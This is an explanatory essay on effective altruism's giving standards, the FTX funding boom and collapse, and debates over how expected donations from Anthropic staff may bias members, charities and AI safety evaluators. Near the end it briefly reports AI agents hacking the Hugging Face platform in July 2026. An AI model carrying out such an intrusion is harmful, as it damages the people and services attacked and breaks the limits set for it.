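MacAskill, Ord and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen defended a modest duty to give in *Giving isn't demanding* (2018). Under their "very weak principle of sacrifice", most middle-class people in affluent countries ought to use at least 10% of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. They argued that the sacrifice is so small that critics cannot reasonably call this duty too demanding. A critic who thinks all giving is optional would still disagree.

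These standards lead to very different results for the engineer on $200,000.

| Standard | What she gives each year | What she keeps before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Singer's strong principle | Nearly everything she doesn't need in order to keep working | A bare living |
| Singer's moderate principle | Whatever she would otherwise spend on things of no moral significance | Depends on her own judgement |
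| Further Pledge, as in the example above | $170,000 | $30,000 |
| 10% pledge | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| MacAskill's definition | No set amount | Up to $200,000 |

A percentage pledge also becomes less of a sacrifice as a person gets richer. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which is extremely generous by the usual 10% standard. Yet each would still keep about $4 billion on average at the IPO price, so the promise would not require any of them to live differently. Under a Further Pledge, they would keep only their allowance, however well the shares did.

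### How much members gave

Giving What We Can grew from 300 members in January 2013 to more than 7,000 pledgers by March 2022, according to the University of Oxford (2022). Giving What We Can's latest count, in *A powerful community of effective givers*, is 11,588.

Many of these people seem to stop giving, or at least stop reporting it. Whitfield (2025) found in *GWWC's 2023–2024 impact evaluation (executive summary)* that only about 30% of pledgers were recording donations on the group's platform five years after signing. Members don't have to record their gifts, so some of the others may still be keeping the pledge. But when the group surveyed people who don't record donations, it found no meaningful sign that most of them were giving. Vasco Grilo, a forum commenter, objected that the website's phrase "strong giving community" would lead readers to overestimate how many people keep the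 pledge. Whitfield replied that the website only states how many people have pledged.

The group estimates that the average pledger gives about $100,000 between signing and retirement. Someone earning $60,000 a year who kept the pledge would reach that total in about seventeen years, so the average probably includes many people who stop early. The next evaluation, Giving What We Can's *GWWC’s 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, concluded that people drop out even faster than Whitfield's team had thought, but that those who stay give more over time.

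The EA Survey covers more of the movement than just pledgers. Rethink Priorities' *Donations*, which analyses the 2020 survey, reports that the median respondent gave 2.14% of their income in 2019, and about a fifth gave 10% or more. Students only partly explain the low median, since full-time workers who earned over $10,000 gave a median of 2.92%, and about 24% of them gave at least 10%. Rethink Priorities found in the 2019 survey that the fraction of all respondents giving at least 10% was also a fifth the year before.

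In the 2020 survey, 1.3% of donors gave 60% of the money. Respondents gave about 9.4% of their income on average, more than four times the median. Rethink Charity cited research estimating that American households give roughly 1.6% to 2.1% of their income at almost every income level. Effective altruists as a group were therefore much more generous than Americans in general, but mostly because of a committed minority. The true figures may be lower, because 31% of respondents skipped the donation question, and people who gave nothing had less reason to answer it.

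Even those who said they were earning to give often gave little. Their median donation in the 2020 survey was 4.58% of income, and only about 30% of them gave at least a tenth, but the median was around 20% among those who had joined the movement between 2009 and 2014. Part of that gap may be due to age and income, or to less committed early members having left before the survey. Earning to give also became less common before the FTX money arrived, falling from 38% of non-student respondents in 2017 to 23% in 2020, though changes in the question's wording make the trend uncertain.

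People who remember a demanding movement may be right about its early members and charity staff. Someone who worked in a basement for £15,000 a year had already given up a lot, whatever percentage they then donated. But by 2019 most survey respondents gave less than a tenth of their income, so any decline since then started from a lower standard than the pledge.

### The FTX money

Money was no longer scarce for some of the movement's causes even before FTX. By 2020 Open Philanthropy could expect to direct about $14 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna. Then FTX made Bankman-Fried and several colleagues extremely rich. By May 2022 he had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and intended to give nearly all of it away. The FTX Future Fund, his foundation's programme for projects to protect humanity's long-term future, aimed to grant between $100 million and $1 billion that year. MacAskill calculated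 that the movement's donors would need to spend about $2 billion a year just to use up the returns on their wealth.

Nathan Young, in *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022), wrote that he had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university, and found it surreal that he could now consider applying for five times as much. Rosenfeld, in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022), remembered meetings where everyone felt uneasy about expensive restaurants. By 2022, local groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners, and people were urging student groups to run all-expenses-paid retreats.

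Rosenfeld thought most of this spending was probably worthwhile, but he worried about how it looked and how it might change the movement's membership. He had begun to hear more objections to the movement's spending than to its ideas, some of them from committed members. People who disliked the spending might leave or never join, leaving only those who didn't mind it.

His other concern was "epistemics", the movement's ability to form accurate beliefs. He described a first-year university student who becomes interested in longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a leading moral priority. If she starts a group, organisations will pay her for her time and fly her to conferences. She then has little reason to question the case for longtermism, or to leave if she has doubts. Rosenfeld had met several organisers who weren't convinced by longtermism but were drawn to it by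 the money. He added that people who receive grants may find it harder to publish criticism like his own.

Some people worried about dishonesty as well as bias. In April 2022, a forum user called CitizenTen wrote "The Vultures Are Circling", which *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a later forum post about the debate, quotes at length. CitizenTen described people boasting online that to win a grant, "all I had to do was pretend to care about x". They were reportedly swapping tips on how to get through grant selection, and one programme was offering $50,000 scholarships with no conditions. On Substack, trevorklee complained that the sums were changing a movement in which people had expected to give money.

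Ben Kuhn developed this worry into a theory the following month. He expected easy money to attract people who only wanted funds or power. He thought losing half the money to them would be bearable, since it would only halve the good the money did. But such people would also have reasons to hide information, promote one another and push out anyone likely to expose them, while honest members would find the movement unpleasant and leave. Without countermeasures, he thought, a movement could end up consisting almost entirely of grifters. He based this theory on a book about corporate managers and on conversations about large companies.

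Commenters doubted that it would go so far. Some pointed out that funders stop paying for projects without results, and that members watch one another closely. Others thought "grifter" was the wrong word, since nearly everyone is somewhat biased towards actions that bring them money and influence. They thought the real danger was that the more self-interested members would slowly gain ground. Kuhn's evidence was also slight, and nobody measured how common grift was. He relied on second-hand remarks, a conversation with one well-funded grant recipient whose project barely fitted the donors' aims, and one earlier case in which the community had expelled someone.

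MacAskill tried to answer the critics in May 2022. He accepted that waste, flattery of donors and poor projects were real dangers, but thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little. People criticise organisations for wasting money, he argued, but hardly ever criticise anyone for failing to found an organisation. He called for "judicious ambition", which meant avoiding extravagance and closing weak projects, but also paying to save time and trying things without long research beforehand. In his view, frugality had become less valuable than in the movement's early days, and extra productivity more valuable. He also reported that the Future Fund had rejected over 95% of applicants in its open call. This is weaker evidence of high standards than it seems, because easy money also attracts more poor applications.

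MacAskill's calculations relied heavily on the example of Bankman-Fried. He wrote that a $200 place at a retreat would pay for itself if it had a better than one in 500,000 chance of inspiring someone to earn and donate $100 million. Ord had estimated that a 10% pledge was worth about $70,000. MacAskill raised this to $2 million by assuming that Bankman-Fried gave away his fortune and none of the other 7,000 pledgers gave anything. Giving What We Can now expects an average new pledger to give about $100,000 over a lifetime, and counts only $15,000 of that as effective giving caused by its own work.

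### Frugality as a signal

In a comment on Rosenfeld's post, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explained why the money made people uneasy. He wrote that living cheaply had once been good evidence of a member's altruism, because few people would fake it, but that it no longer was.

A costly signal is behaviour that shows commitment because it is hard to fake. MacAskill gave the example of a person who lives on rice and beans and donates much of their income. Someone who only wants to look altruistic would find that life miserable, so an observer can reasonably believe the person is sincere. If the same person flies business class, the observer can't tell whether they are a sincere altruist saving energy for important work or just enjoy the comfort.

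In the early years, members earned little, gave money away and held views that most people found odd, so anyone who stayed was probably sincere. Members could trust strangers at a conference without checking much. Once the movement began to offer grants, flights and good salaries, an insincere person could profit by joining. Sincere members also began to spend more, so a comfortable life no longer suggested that someone was insincere. These changes made it harder for members to trust each other, even if no existing member's values had changed.

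Todd did not want the old frugality back. It had led people to refuse small expenses that would clearly have paid off, such as a larger table at a student fair, and to worry about minor savings instead of their main goal. It caused guilt and burnout. It also kept out people who wanted an ordinary middle-class family life, as well as those from poor backgrounds or with dependents, who couldn't live on very little.

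Several commenters had seen the signal work in the opposite direction. Evhub had taken the movement's early reluctance to spend as a sign that members cared more about looking altruistic than about results. Ben West, who was hiring at the time, heard more candidates ask why the pay wasn't above market rates, if the work was so important, than ask why it was so high. His applicants may not have been typical, and people who disliked high pay might not have applied.

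Todd suggested replacements for frugality, including intense focus on the top priority, enthusiasm for the subject, willingness to try unconventional projects that might fail, and giving at least 10%. Most of these are easy to imitate. A person who wants a grant can learn to talk enthusiastically about the most important problems, and CitizenTen said people were doing this. Giving 10% is better evidence of altruism because it costs money and the donor can prove it with receipts, though it reveals less about someone with a very high salary. Another commenter, weeatquince, proposed that organisations look for evidence of altruism when they hire and promote people, and that outsiders review what organisations achieve. These checks take more work than noticing whether someone lives frugally, but they examine conduct more directly.

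Bankman-Fried's case shows how misleading a frugal image can be. MacAskill praised him for being a vegan and driving a Toyota Corolla. Driving a cheap car is hardly a sacrifice for a man worth $24 billion, and even a sincere sacrifice would not have shown whether his customers' money was safe.

### After the collapse

FTX failed in November 2022, about six months after these exchanges. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* wrote that the Future Fund had awarded only about $150 million to $200 million by then, some of it to bioscience firms and other recipients with no clear connection to effective altruism. Some groups returned their grants voluntarily. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, repaid money in a settlement.

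The grants were small compared with the billions people had planned for, so much of the change in spending habits in early 2022 was a response to money the movement expected but never received.

Immediately after FTX collapsed, Lewars (2022) wrote about how fragile the movement's funding was. MacAskill had hoped that the Future Fund would make funding more diverse by letting many "regrantors" choose recipients, but the money still came from one fortune. 80,000 Hours, which had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example of an ambitious career, withdrew its endorsement and published changes to its advice in May 2023.

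The clearest structural reform was the break-up of Effective Ventures. Its *Trustees' Report* (2025) describes projects moving into new legal entities, and Giving What We Can had already left. Separation should make it harder for a legal claim against one project to threaten the others. In August 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced that it would take a "principles-first" approach, promoting the movement's general ideas over any single cause. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that the organisation has since made growth a priority again.

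Rosenfeld had also suggested that the movement put more emphasis on members' own giving. It has since done so, though not necessarily because of him. Giving What We Can changed its strategy in early 2024 to concentrate on pledges. About 600 people took the 10% pledge in 2023, 900 in 2024 and 1,100 in 2025. The organisation's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) set a target of roughly 1,500 for 2026.

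No comparable reform dealt with how the movement should behave when money is plentiful. The collapse removed most of the money that people had been arguing about, and the argument stopped. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, which appeared when Anthropic's listing was still a prospect, describes the 2022 debate as barely begun. It also quotes the blogger Ozy, who complained in early 2024 that parts of the movement still admired travel, adventure and the company of famous people, when every dollar could help save a life. One reply to the post pointed out that MacAskill's 2022 essay had left out the important question of whether the donors had obtained their money ethically.

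In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, abrahamrowe (2026) recalled drafting a post critical of the Carrick Flynn campaign around six months before FTX failed, and regretted not posting it to the forum. That regret was one reason abrahamrowe wrote openly in May 2026, when the prospect of Anthropic's money seemed to be lowering the movement's standards again.

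## Are pay, status and the search for donors changing how members behave?

Some effective altruists think pay, status and the search for donors are changing how members behave, and a few have noticed the change in themselves. Nearly all the evidence is testimony, most of it posted on the EA Forum. Anthropic's job advertisements show that the company pays very well, but not whether the people who take these jobs, or those who seek their favour, end up doing less good.

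### Rowe's essay

Abraham Rowe has given the fullest account. In May 2026 he was leaving his job to start a charity focused on one narrow intervention. His own comparisons and other people's suggested that he would do the most good there, but people in the movement kept giving him the impression that he was making a major mistake.

He said employers offered him supposedly impactful jobs that paid vastly more than he needed and had no clear benefit for the world. He felt daily pressure to move to San Francisco, where people told him he could multiply his influence over the future by a factor of 10 to 1,000. He said many people he knew were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. He had once trusted any stranger he met through the movement, but now he regularly met people who seemed to want only to reach his richer and more powerful friends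 through him.

Rowe inferred that the movement had begun to push its members in the wrong direction. He had always valued how much it asks of people, because that helped him make hard choices. Now his strongest temptations to do less good than he could came from the movement itself. He also feared that a reputation for funding anything vaguely aligned would attract the wrong people, as he thought it had when FTX's money arrived.

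But he also called Anthropic a legitimate company, described many of its staff as thoughtful and generous, and expected the new money to do good overall. He saw nothing like the corruption of the FTX period. He wrote that perhaps the movement was as rigorous as ever and he just fitted in less well. In a reply to a reader, he wondered whether his complaint was about something real or was just nostalgia.

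Rowe also tested his own motives by imagining that the tempting jobs paid only what he already earned, or brought him no closer to power. He found that they lost all their appeal. The reasoning is that a job's benefit to other people doesn't usually depend on its salary, so if a lower salary makes the job unattractive, that benefit was not the main attraction.

A person who would give away half of a $400,000 salary does more good if she earns more, so when she applies the test she should imagine losing only the half she would keep. Closeness to power is harder to set aside, because influence may be how the job does good. An adviser whom ministers ignore has lost the purpose of the work as well as its glamour. The test also assesses motives rather than results, since a surgeon who operates for the money still saves patients. It gave Rowe a reason to distrust his enthusiasm for the San Francisco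 jobs, but he could not use it to judge whether those jobs were worse than his charity.

Rowe wrote that it would be "a glorious coincidence" if the most enjoyable and prestigious thing he could do was also the most useful. Max Görlitz replied that this reminded him of an older warning in the movement about "surprising and suspicious convergence". If someone ranks twenty jobs by how pleasant they are and again by how much good they do, and the rankings are unrelated, there is a one in twenty chance that the same job tops both. Someone who reports this result may have been lucky, or may have adjusted the second ranking to suit the first.

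An invented example shows why the second explanation deserves attention. Suppose that 100 people each compare twenty jobs, and that the most pleasant job is also the most useful for five of them, as chance would predict. If a fifth of the other 95 wrongly convince themselves that this is true for them too, 24 people will say that their favourite job does the most good, and 19 of them will be wrong. In practice the two rankings are probably related, since people tend to work harder at what they enjoy, and Rowe accepted that money makes many useful things possible. The most pleasant job would then be the most useful more often than in this example, but people would still need to check whether theirs is.

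### Pay and the pull of San Francisco

In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). They also receive shares.

Charities that work on AI safety have to compete with such offers when they recruit. Rowe's instinct was that they should pay enough for people to raise a family and save for retirement, but he admitted that this rule "collapses" when an employer competes with the market. James Özden, who has worked at a foundation, was also torn. He worried that generous salaries would bring in less committed people, but was also glad that the movement could afford very good ones. He had noticed more individuals and organisations "functionally cosplaying" an interest in effective altruism to improve their chances of funding. This is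 one person's impression, though it matches what Rowe reported.

Anthropic's leaders seem to share part of the concern. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that the sums involved could make it harder to keep staff who believe in the mission. Fore cites an Axios report that interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Like Rowe's test, this is a way to see what remains without the money. But Rowe was questioning himself and had no reason to cheat, whereas a candidate can guess which answer the interviewer hopes for. Some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching for the company's hiring process. One candidate who wrote about the interview on an anonymous website had answered honestly that a fall to zero would not make them happy, though that doesn't show they would have opposed the decision.

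The pressure to move to San Francisco is easier to document. In *If you work in the Animal movement*, Weinstock, who leads the San Francisco work of the animal welfare funding coordinator Senterra Funders, told everyone who works for animals to move there unless they could not, including the heads of large organisations. Weinstock argued that people in one small city now decide where enormous resources go, while the animal movement has only about 2,000 people and $300 million a year. If its members lived there and befriended the city's rich, Weinstock suggested, the rich might come to care about factory farming, partly "because we are their friends and they like us". AI safety groups had already gathered in the Bay Area, and Weinstock thought this had made them faster and better coordinated.

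Weinstock had no specific jobs to offer, but promised help with cheap accommodation, introductions and project ideas. Weinstock, who is Australian and had dreaded the move, was also asking for a real sacrifice, and added in a postscript that Washington, China and perhaps India or Brazil might be acceptable too. One commenter asked how living near AI developers would actually help animals. Another cited Rowe's unease and compared the post's tone to the excitement around Sam Bankman-Fried. *welcome to may*, a newsletter from Effective Altruism SF, carried the same passage about San Francisco becoming the capital of the world and congratulated the winners of an essay contest on how to manage "the coming torrent of funding".

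These posts confirm that people in the movement publicly urge others to move near the money. A reader of Rowe's essay had doubted that anyone was promising such enormous multiples of impact, and Weinstock's post gives no such figure. Neither Rowe nor Weinstock said how many people have followed the advice.

### Honest disagreement or self-deception

Mjreard, a forum user, suggested more charitably that other people simply disagreed with Rowe about what does the most good. If they sincerely believe he would achieve more in San Francisco, their advice is honest. Mjreard thought it better to debate particular projects than the general mood, and expected that even Anthropic's staff would defend moving to the city only as a means to a more specific goal.

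This is a good way to settle whether a given project is worthwhile, but not whether money has influenced people's opinions, because money would do so by making the lucrative option look more useful. Khullani, another reader, made the related point that people may give advice in good faith, and feel that it is accurate, even though it reflects what their group rewards.

Denkenberger objected that Rowe was describing an unusual position, that of someone with a surplus of lucrative job offers, and that probably thousands of well-qualified people had applied for jobs in the movement without getting one. Denkenberger estimated that each vacancy attracts between 30 and 300 applicants. If all applicants have an equal chance, someone who applies for 20 jobs has about a 49% chance of at least one offer when each job has 30 applicants, and about a 6.5% chance when each has 300.

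Denkenberger pointed out that the FTX Future Fund had left large funding gaps in global poverty and animal welfare, and even in biosecurity and nuclear security. More money could also do good without being spent on hiring people from the movement, for instance if it went to cash transfers to poor people or stockpiles of protective equipment. Rowe accepted that his claims had been too broad. His account is therefore best read as describing well-connected people, mostly around AI, who are also the most likely to deal with Anthropic and its staff.

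The sharpest exchange was about whether money and power corrupt people inside AI companies. Nick Laing, who works in global health in Uganda, said forum users resist giving any weight to conflicts of interest, even when the person making an argument has a huge amount to gain. He thought they were naive to be surprised when people left AI safety for "capabilities" work, which makes AI systems more powerful. He wanted readers to somewhat discount the opinions of people with such conflicts, while still debating the substance. He said he had felt power's corrupting effect a little himself, from having very modest influence in his own field.

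Ben West asked for examples and found the usual ones weak. He thought that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had wanted to make a profit from the beginning, and that the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, held unusual moral and factual views that led them to the opposite conclusion from most effective altruists. When Marcus Abramovitch mentioned safety trainees who now work on Anthropic's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, West replied that the few he knew had already been inclined to find such work acceptable. One person had told him that they mainly learned from a safety fellowship that they did not share the other fellows' fear of human extinction.

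Caleb Parikh answered that corruption rarely leaves the kind of evidence West was asking for. If money did sway clever people from this community, he said, they would still seem thoughtful and have reasons that were hard to dismiss quickly. West replied that Parikh was giving one hypothesis special treatment. People who regretted capabilities work had most often told West that they had known they disagreed with the company's leaders but thought leaving would be even worse. To prevent such regrets, he would focus on giving these people somewhere else to go.

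Both men had a point. If people swayed by money look the same from outside as people who aren't, someone's plausible reasons can't show whether money has changed their mind. The useful evidence would be a record of people's beliefs before and after they joined a company, compared with the views of similar people who didn't join. None of the participants had such a record, though West's anecdotes fit the idea that companies attract people who already find the work acceptable.

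Michael Townsend, who moved from Giving What We Can to work on AI, agreed with Rowe in the abstract but didn't know what taking the danger seriously would involve. He worried that people might respond by retreating to morally simpler work and so do less good. Abramovitch suggested that anyone with new power should regularly explain their decisions to a smart friend they had before gaining it, who has no incentive to agree. Rowe tentatively suggested keeping different kinds of power apart, so that rich members don't automatically gain social standing and admired members don't automatically gain money. He drew on *Distinction*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's book about taste and social class. He thought the change would be hard to bring about from below.

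### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

At least one person, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, left a detailed record of his views before he joined Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team that studied how much was at stake in advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was going to help design Claude's character, including the written principles that describe how it should behave.

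He thought this might be the best way for him to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI, though he was not confident. The work suited his background, and he wanted to see first-hand the pressures he had written about from a distance. He thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because an AI company can do some useful things that outsiders cannot, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the newest models and sharing the results. He also felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He was less sure that Anthropic does more good than harm than he wanted to be, but he did not think his choice depended on it, because a person can sometimes do good inside a harmful institution.

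Carlsmith combined this praise with severe criticism. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's entire future. He believed no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company develop superintelligence given what we know now. He thought Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race at some point, and wished he were more confident that it would.

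Carlsmith also listed ways the job might affect him. He would spend his days among people with similar views, might find it harder to speak freely, and would have money at stake. He negotiated to need the company's approval only for writing about his own work there. He planned to stay in touch with people who saw AI differently, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value.

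A reader asked Carlsmith why he was taking shares, since he could lose a fortune if he ever concluded that a model was unsafe to train further or release. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it, though he might still hesitate to risk his salary. But he said the amount was too large to turn down casually. It could pay for donations, and he also gave some weight to security, freedom and his family. He decided to accept the shares for now, and perhaps give them up later, while he kept discussing the question with friends and colleagues.

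Carlsmith's statement is unusually frank, but outsiders still cannot tell whether he would have taken the job at his old salary. He does not mention pay among his reasons for taking it, though some of his reasons for accepting the shares have nothing to do with helping others. The statement is more useful as a baseline, because if he later becomes much less worried about Anthropic, readers can compare his new arguments with those he published before he had anything to lose.

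Another Anthropic employee replied that equity accounted for only a tiny fraction of their bias. They thought their social circle, a stable and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge influenced them more. Someone objected that people often fail to notice what influences them. If the employee is right, though, refusing shares would leave most of the bias, since employees would still have their salary and their friends at the company.

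People who don't work at AI companies can also have money at stake. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suspected that many people in the movement had put much of their savings into AI stocks, and called for members to disclose their investments. The commenter wanted the world to go well, but admitted to feeling happier when their brokerage account rises by 3% than when they hear that powerful AI is much further away than expected. Few people admit this publicly, so it is hard to guess how common the feeling is.

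### Why charities pitch to Anthropic's staff

The search for donors also changes behaviour in a more ordinary way, by leading charities to contact AI company employees unprompted. Peter Singer told Pollard that the new wealth was "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty, and any charity that believes this has good reason to approach the people who have it. Jack, an adviser who runs Ultra Philanthropy, reports in *How (not) to fundraise from Anthropic staff* that employees of leading AI companies say they each receive up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers.

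ElliotTep, who also works at Senterra Funders, explained in *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems* why this happens even if every charity means well. Sending one message takes little effort and may win a large gift. But once hundreds of charities do the same, each has to hire fundraisers to keep up, and the donors have no time to judge the pitches.

Suppose 100 equally good charities share $100 million. If none of them pitches to donors, each receives $1 million. A charity that pitches alone receives $1.5 million but spends $100,000 on fundraising. If all of them pitch, each receives $1 million again but also spends $100,000 on fundraising. A charity that doesn't pitch when all the others do receives only $500,000. These invented figures give each charity the following result after costs.

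| | The others hold back | The others pitch |
|---|---|---|
| This charity holds back | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| This charity pitches | $1.4 million | $0.9 million |

Pitching leaves a charity $400,000 better off whatever the others do, so every charity pitches, and each ends up with $100,000 less than if none had. Together they spend $10 million competing with one another. The loss grows if irritated donors then give less.

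Competition also tempts people to be less than honest. ElliotTep had seen charities describe a project to reduce chicken suffering as climate work because the donor cared about the climate, and people ask for advice when they really wanted money. He quoted Özden, who noticed that people listened to him more attentively and laughed more at his jokes after he joined a foundation. Anthropic employees may have to wonder which new friends will ask them for grants. Donors who feel deceived are likely to give less the following year, and those who can't trust charities' claims must spend more time checking them.

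ElliotTep asked fundraisers to state their requests openly and to let their friendships with donors be real. This is hard to reconcile with the advice of his colleague Weinstock, who asks people to move to a city and make friends partly so that its residents will fund animal welfare. A commenter who raises money for global health thought ElliotTep's two recommendations could also conflict with each other, because an early, direct request can spoil a real friendship. The commenter sometimes couldn't tell whether they were enjoying a donor's company or pursuing an agenda. Rowe had described being similarly unsure of other people's motives when he met strangers who seemed interested mainly in his friends.

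### Giving through funds

Both Jack and ElliotTep recommended that charities apply to funds, which pool money from many donors and employ specialists to choose the recipients. ElliotTep said most Anthropic employees he had spoken to preferred this, since they worked 60 to 80 hours a week and didn't want to become grantmakers. A specialist can compare hundreds of applications, but an employee who receives one message can't tell how that charity compares with the rest. Funds can also tell donors about good projects that the funds can't afford to support.

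Rowe objected that there are few funds, that they hold similar views, and that sending most of the money through them would leave a few dozen people in charge of it. This would reduce grift, but also experiments and risky ideas. In his own field, for example, he thought most of the benefit of campaigns for farmed animals came from the first $20 million to $40 million spent each year, yet no animal fund had been set up by people who shared his doubts about spending more. Another funder strongly disagreed, pointing to the many countries where fewer than five people work on corporate welfare campaigns. Neither could settle the matter in a comment thread, but if Rowe is right and every fund disagrees with him, they will all make the same mistake.

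Commenters also quickly noticed that ElliotTep's employer recommends funds to Anthropic donors, which he had disclosed in a footnote. One commenter, whom he addressed as Nick, replied that discouraging charities from approaching donors could help Senterra raise more money and gain influence. Nick also doubted that funds would solve the problem, since thousands of funds had as much right to lobby Anthropic's staff as any charity did. ElliotTep conceded that everything in his post conveniently agreed with his job, but said that it was true and that the donors had asked for funds.

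Jack's post met the same response. He advised charities to become "legibly excellent", meaning highly rated by evaluators whom AI staff already trust, and ended by recommending several advisers, including his own firm. A commenter named Siobhan read this as telling charities to satisfy the existing gatekeepers, and said that middlemen tend to dislike being bypassed. Jack acknowledged that the advice was "at best convenient" for him. He also argued for creating many more independent advisers, who would compete with his firm. Another commenter warned that speculation about people's motives discourages cooperation and should require strong evidence.

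The warning about suspicious convergence applies to these advisers as much as to job seekers, because the arrangement they consider best for the movement is also best for their employers. This is a reason to check their claims separately. Several people who deal with the donors, including critics of funds, accept that unsolicited pitches are a nuisance. The claim that charities gain nothing from them is less certain. Jack wrote that cold emails almost never work and harm the sender's chances, but Siobhan had won donations that way, and another commenter was willing to bet that cold emails raise more money. ElliotTep's argument also depends on pitching giving a charity some advantage, since otherwise charities would stop out of self-interest alone.

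If pitching does work, asking charities not to pitch means asking them to give up money for everyone's benefit. They are more likely to agree if the funds are open to newcomers and differ from one another. Several people proposed funding circles, where donors meet and decide together what to fund, as a compromise between answering every email and handing all the money to a fund.

### Acting before the money arrives

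The expected gifts have also led some people to give more. Jeff Kaufman usually donates half his income. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) considered donating some of his savings as well, because he thought a dollar given before Anthropic's staff could donate would do more than one given afterwards.

Kaufman imagined that other people would give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and that he had $200,000 to add. If he splits his money evenly, the charity receives $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If he gives it all now, the charity receives $1.2 million and then $10 million. Giving the second $100,000 now increases this year's budget by 9%, but giving it next year would increase that year's budget by only 1%. Charities also need time to hire and train people, so early money can prepare them to use later gifts well. Kaufman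 regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

He recognised that Anthropic might fail, that its staff might have to wait a long time to sell their shares, or that they might support different causes. David Manheim replied that the argument depends on the cause, since someone who favours a pause in AI development shouldn't expect much help from Anthropic's donors, while research into how AI models work will probably attract them. Laing doubted that so much money would come, because he expected people's values to drift once they became rich.

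Vasco Grilo questioned the tenfold increase, which would take the movement's funding from about $900 million a year to about $9 billion. If a tenth of the staff pledges and matching shares brought in about $700 million a year instead, funding would rise by a factor of about 1.8. In Kaufman's example, the disputed $100,000 would then raise this year's budget by 9% and next year's by about 6%, so giving early would be only slightly better. Grilo also expected the largest funders to have anticipated the change and spent more in advance.

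The listing came sooner than many had predicted. A prediction market that Kaufman cited put the median date in June 2027, and Michael Dickens guessed a 50% chance that it would never happen. But most of the staff's shares remain locked up until spring 2027, so a donor who accepts Kaufman's reasoning still has a few months to act on it.

Relying on money from Anthropic's donors is riskier for people changing careers than for people making donations. Kaufman loses little if the money never comes, because his gifts will have done some good anyway. Someone who leaves a secure job to start an organisation that only those donors would fund may lose their income and find it hard to go back. According to one forum commenter, many people gave up well-paid jobs in 2022 to start AI safety organisations, and the FTX money disappeared a few months later. The commenter guessed that hundreds of people might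 have made costly career moves like this, but had no count.

Jack advised charities to prepare detailed plans for growth, since many donors want to fund work that can use two or three times as much money next year. He also expected the funding bar to fall in every area, which would give charities "more wiggle room on cost-effectiveness". This is partly what Rowe feared, though some of it is unavoidable. A funder with more money will end up considering projects that do less good per dollar, and should still fund them if they do enough good. Funders can do that while checking claims just as carefully and without rewarding people who merely sound committed.

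Rapid growth would also expose many organisations to the same risk. If Anthropic's share price collapsed after they had expanded, they would all lose funding at once, and their staff would all be looking for work. A charity can limit the damage by hiring only after donors have moved shares into donor-advised funds, and by keeping enough money in reserve to close a project gradually.

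## Could gifts from Anthropic staff bias the field that watches the company?

Gifts from Anthropic's staff could bias the organisations that watch the company, even if no donor asks for a favour. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and staff can't transfer most of their shares until spring 2027. But the AI safety field would struggle to resist such a bias, because one funder already supplies more than half of its philanthropic money and a small number of people choose most of the recipients.

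### From the movement to the evaluators

A writer on the EA Forum laid out the argument in March 2026. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was one of the most important causes, so some of them joined AI companies. A few of those companies, including Anthropic, became enormously valuable and made their staff rich. The staff now want to give away much of this wealth through advisers and funds the movement created. Some of the money will go to groups that evaluate AI companies, and those groups will then depend on people who profit when the companies do well, even though nobody planned this and everyone involved may be sincere.

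The early steps, such as Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, have already happened. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, responded to the move with one word, "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her.

The Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But a reviewer who owns no shares in Anthropic could still rely on gifts from people who do. Transformer quoted Karnofsky as writing that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

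Some of these nonprofits already do important work. When AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in an interview that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

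The forum writer thought the last step was the weakest, because a community that funds what it believes in is not obviously captured. The writer answered that capture begins when a group's funding makes it less able to publish findings that threaten the funder, whether or not it has any yet. It is unsound for a drug company to fund the institute that evaluates its drugs, even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest.

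The writer also explained why mistakes might go uncorrected. A charity that distributes malaria nets can count the nets and estimate the deaths it prevents, so it can find out whether it was wrong. Much AI safety work aims to prevent catastrophes that have never happened. Funders therefore have to rely on expert opinion about which work is useful, and many of the experts work at AI companies or at organisations the movement supports. If those experts share a mistaken view, applicants will learn to fit their proposals to it, and the funders will see what looks like success.

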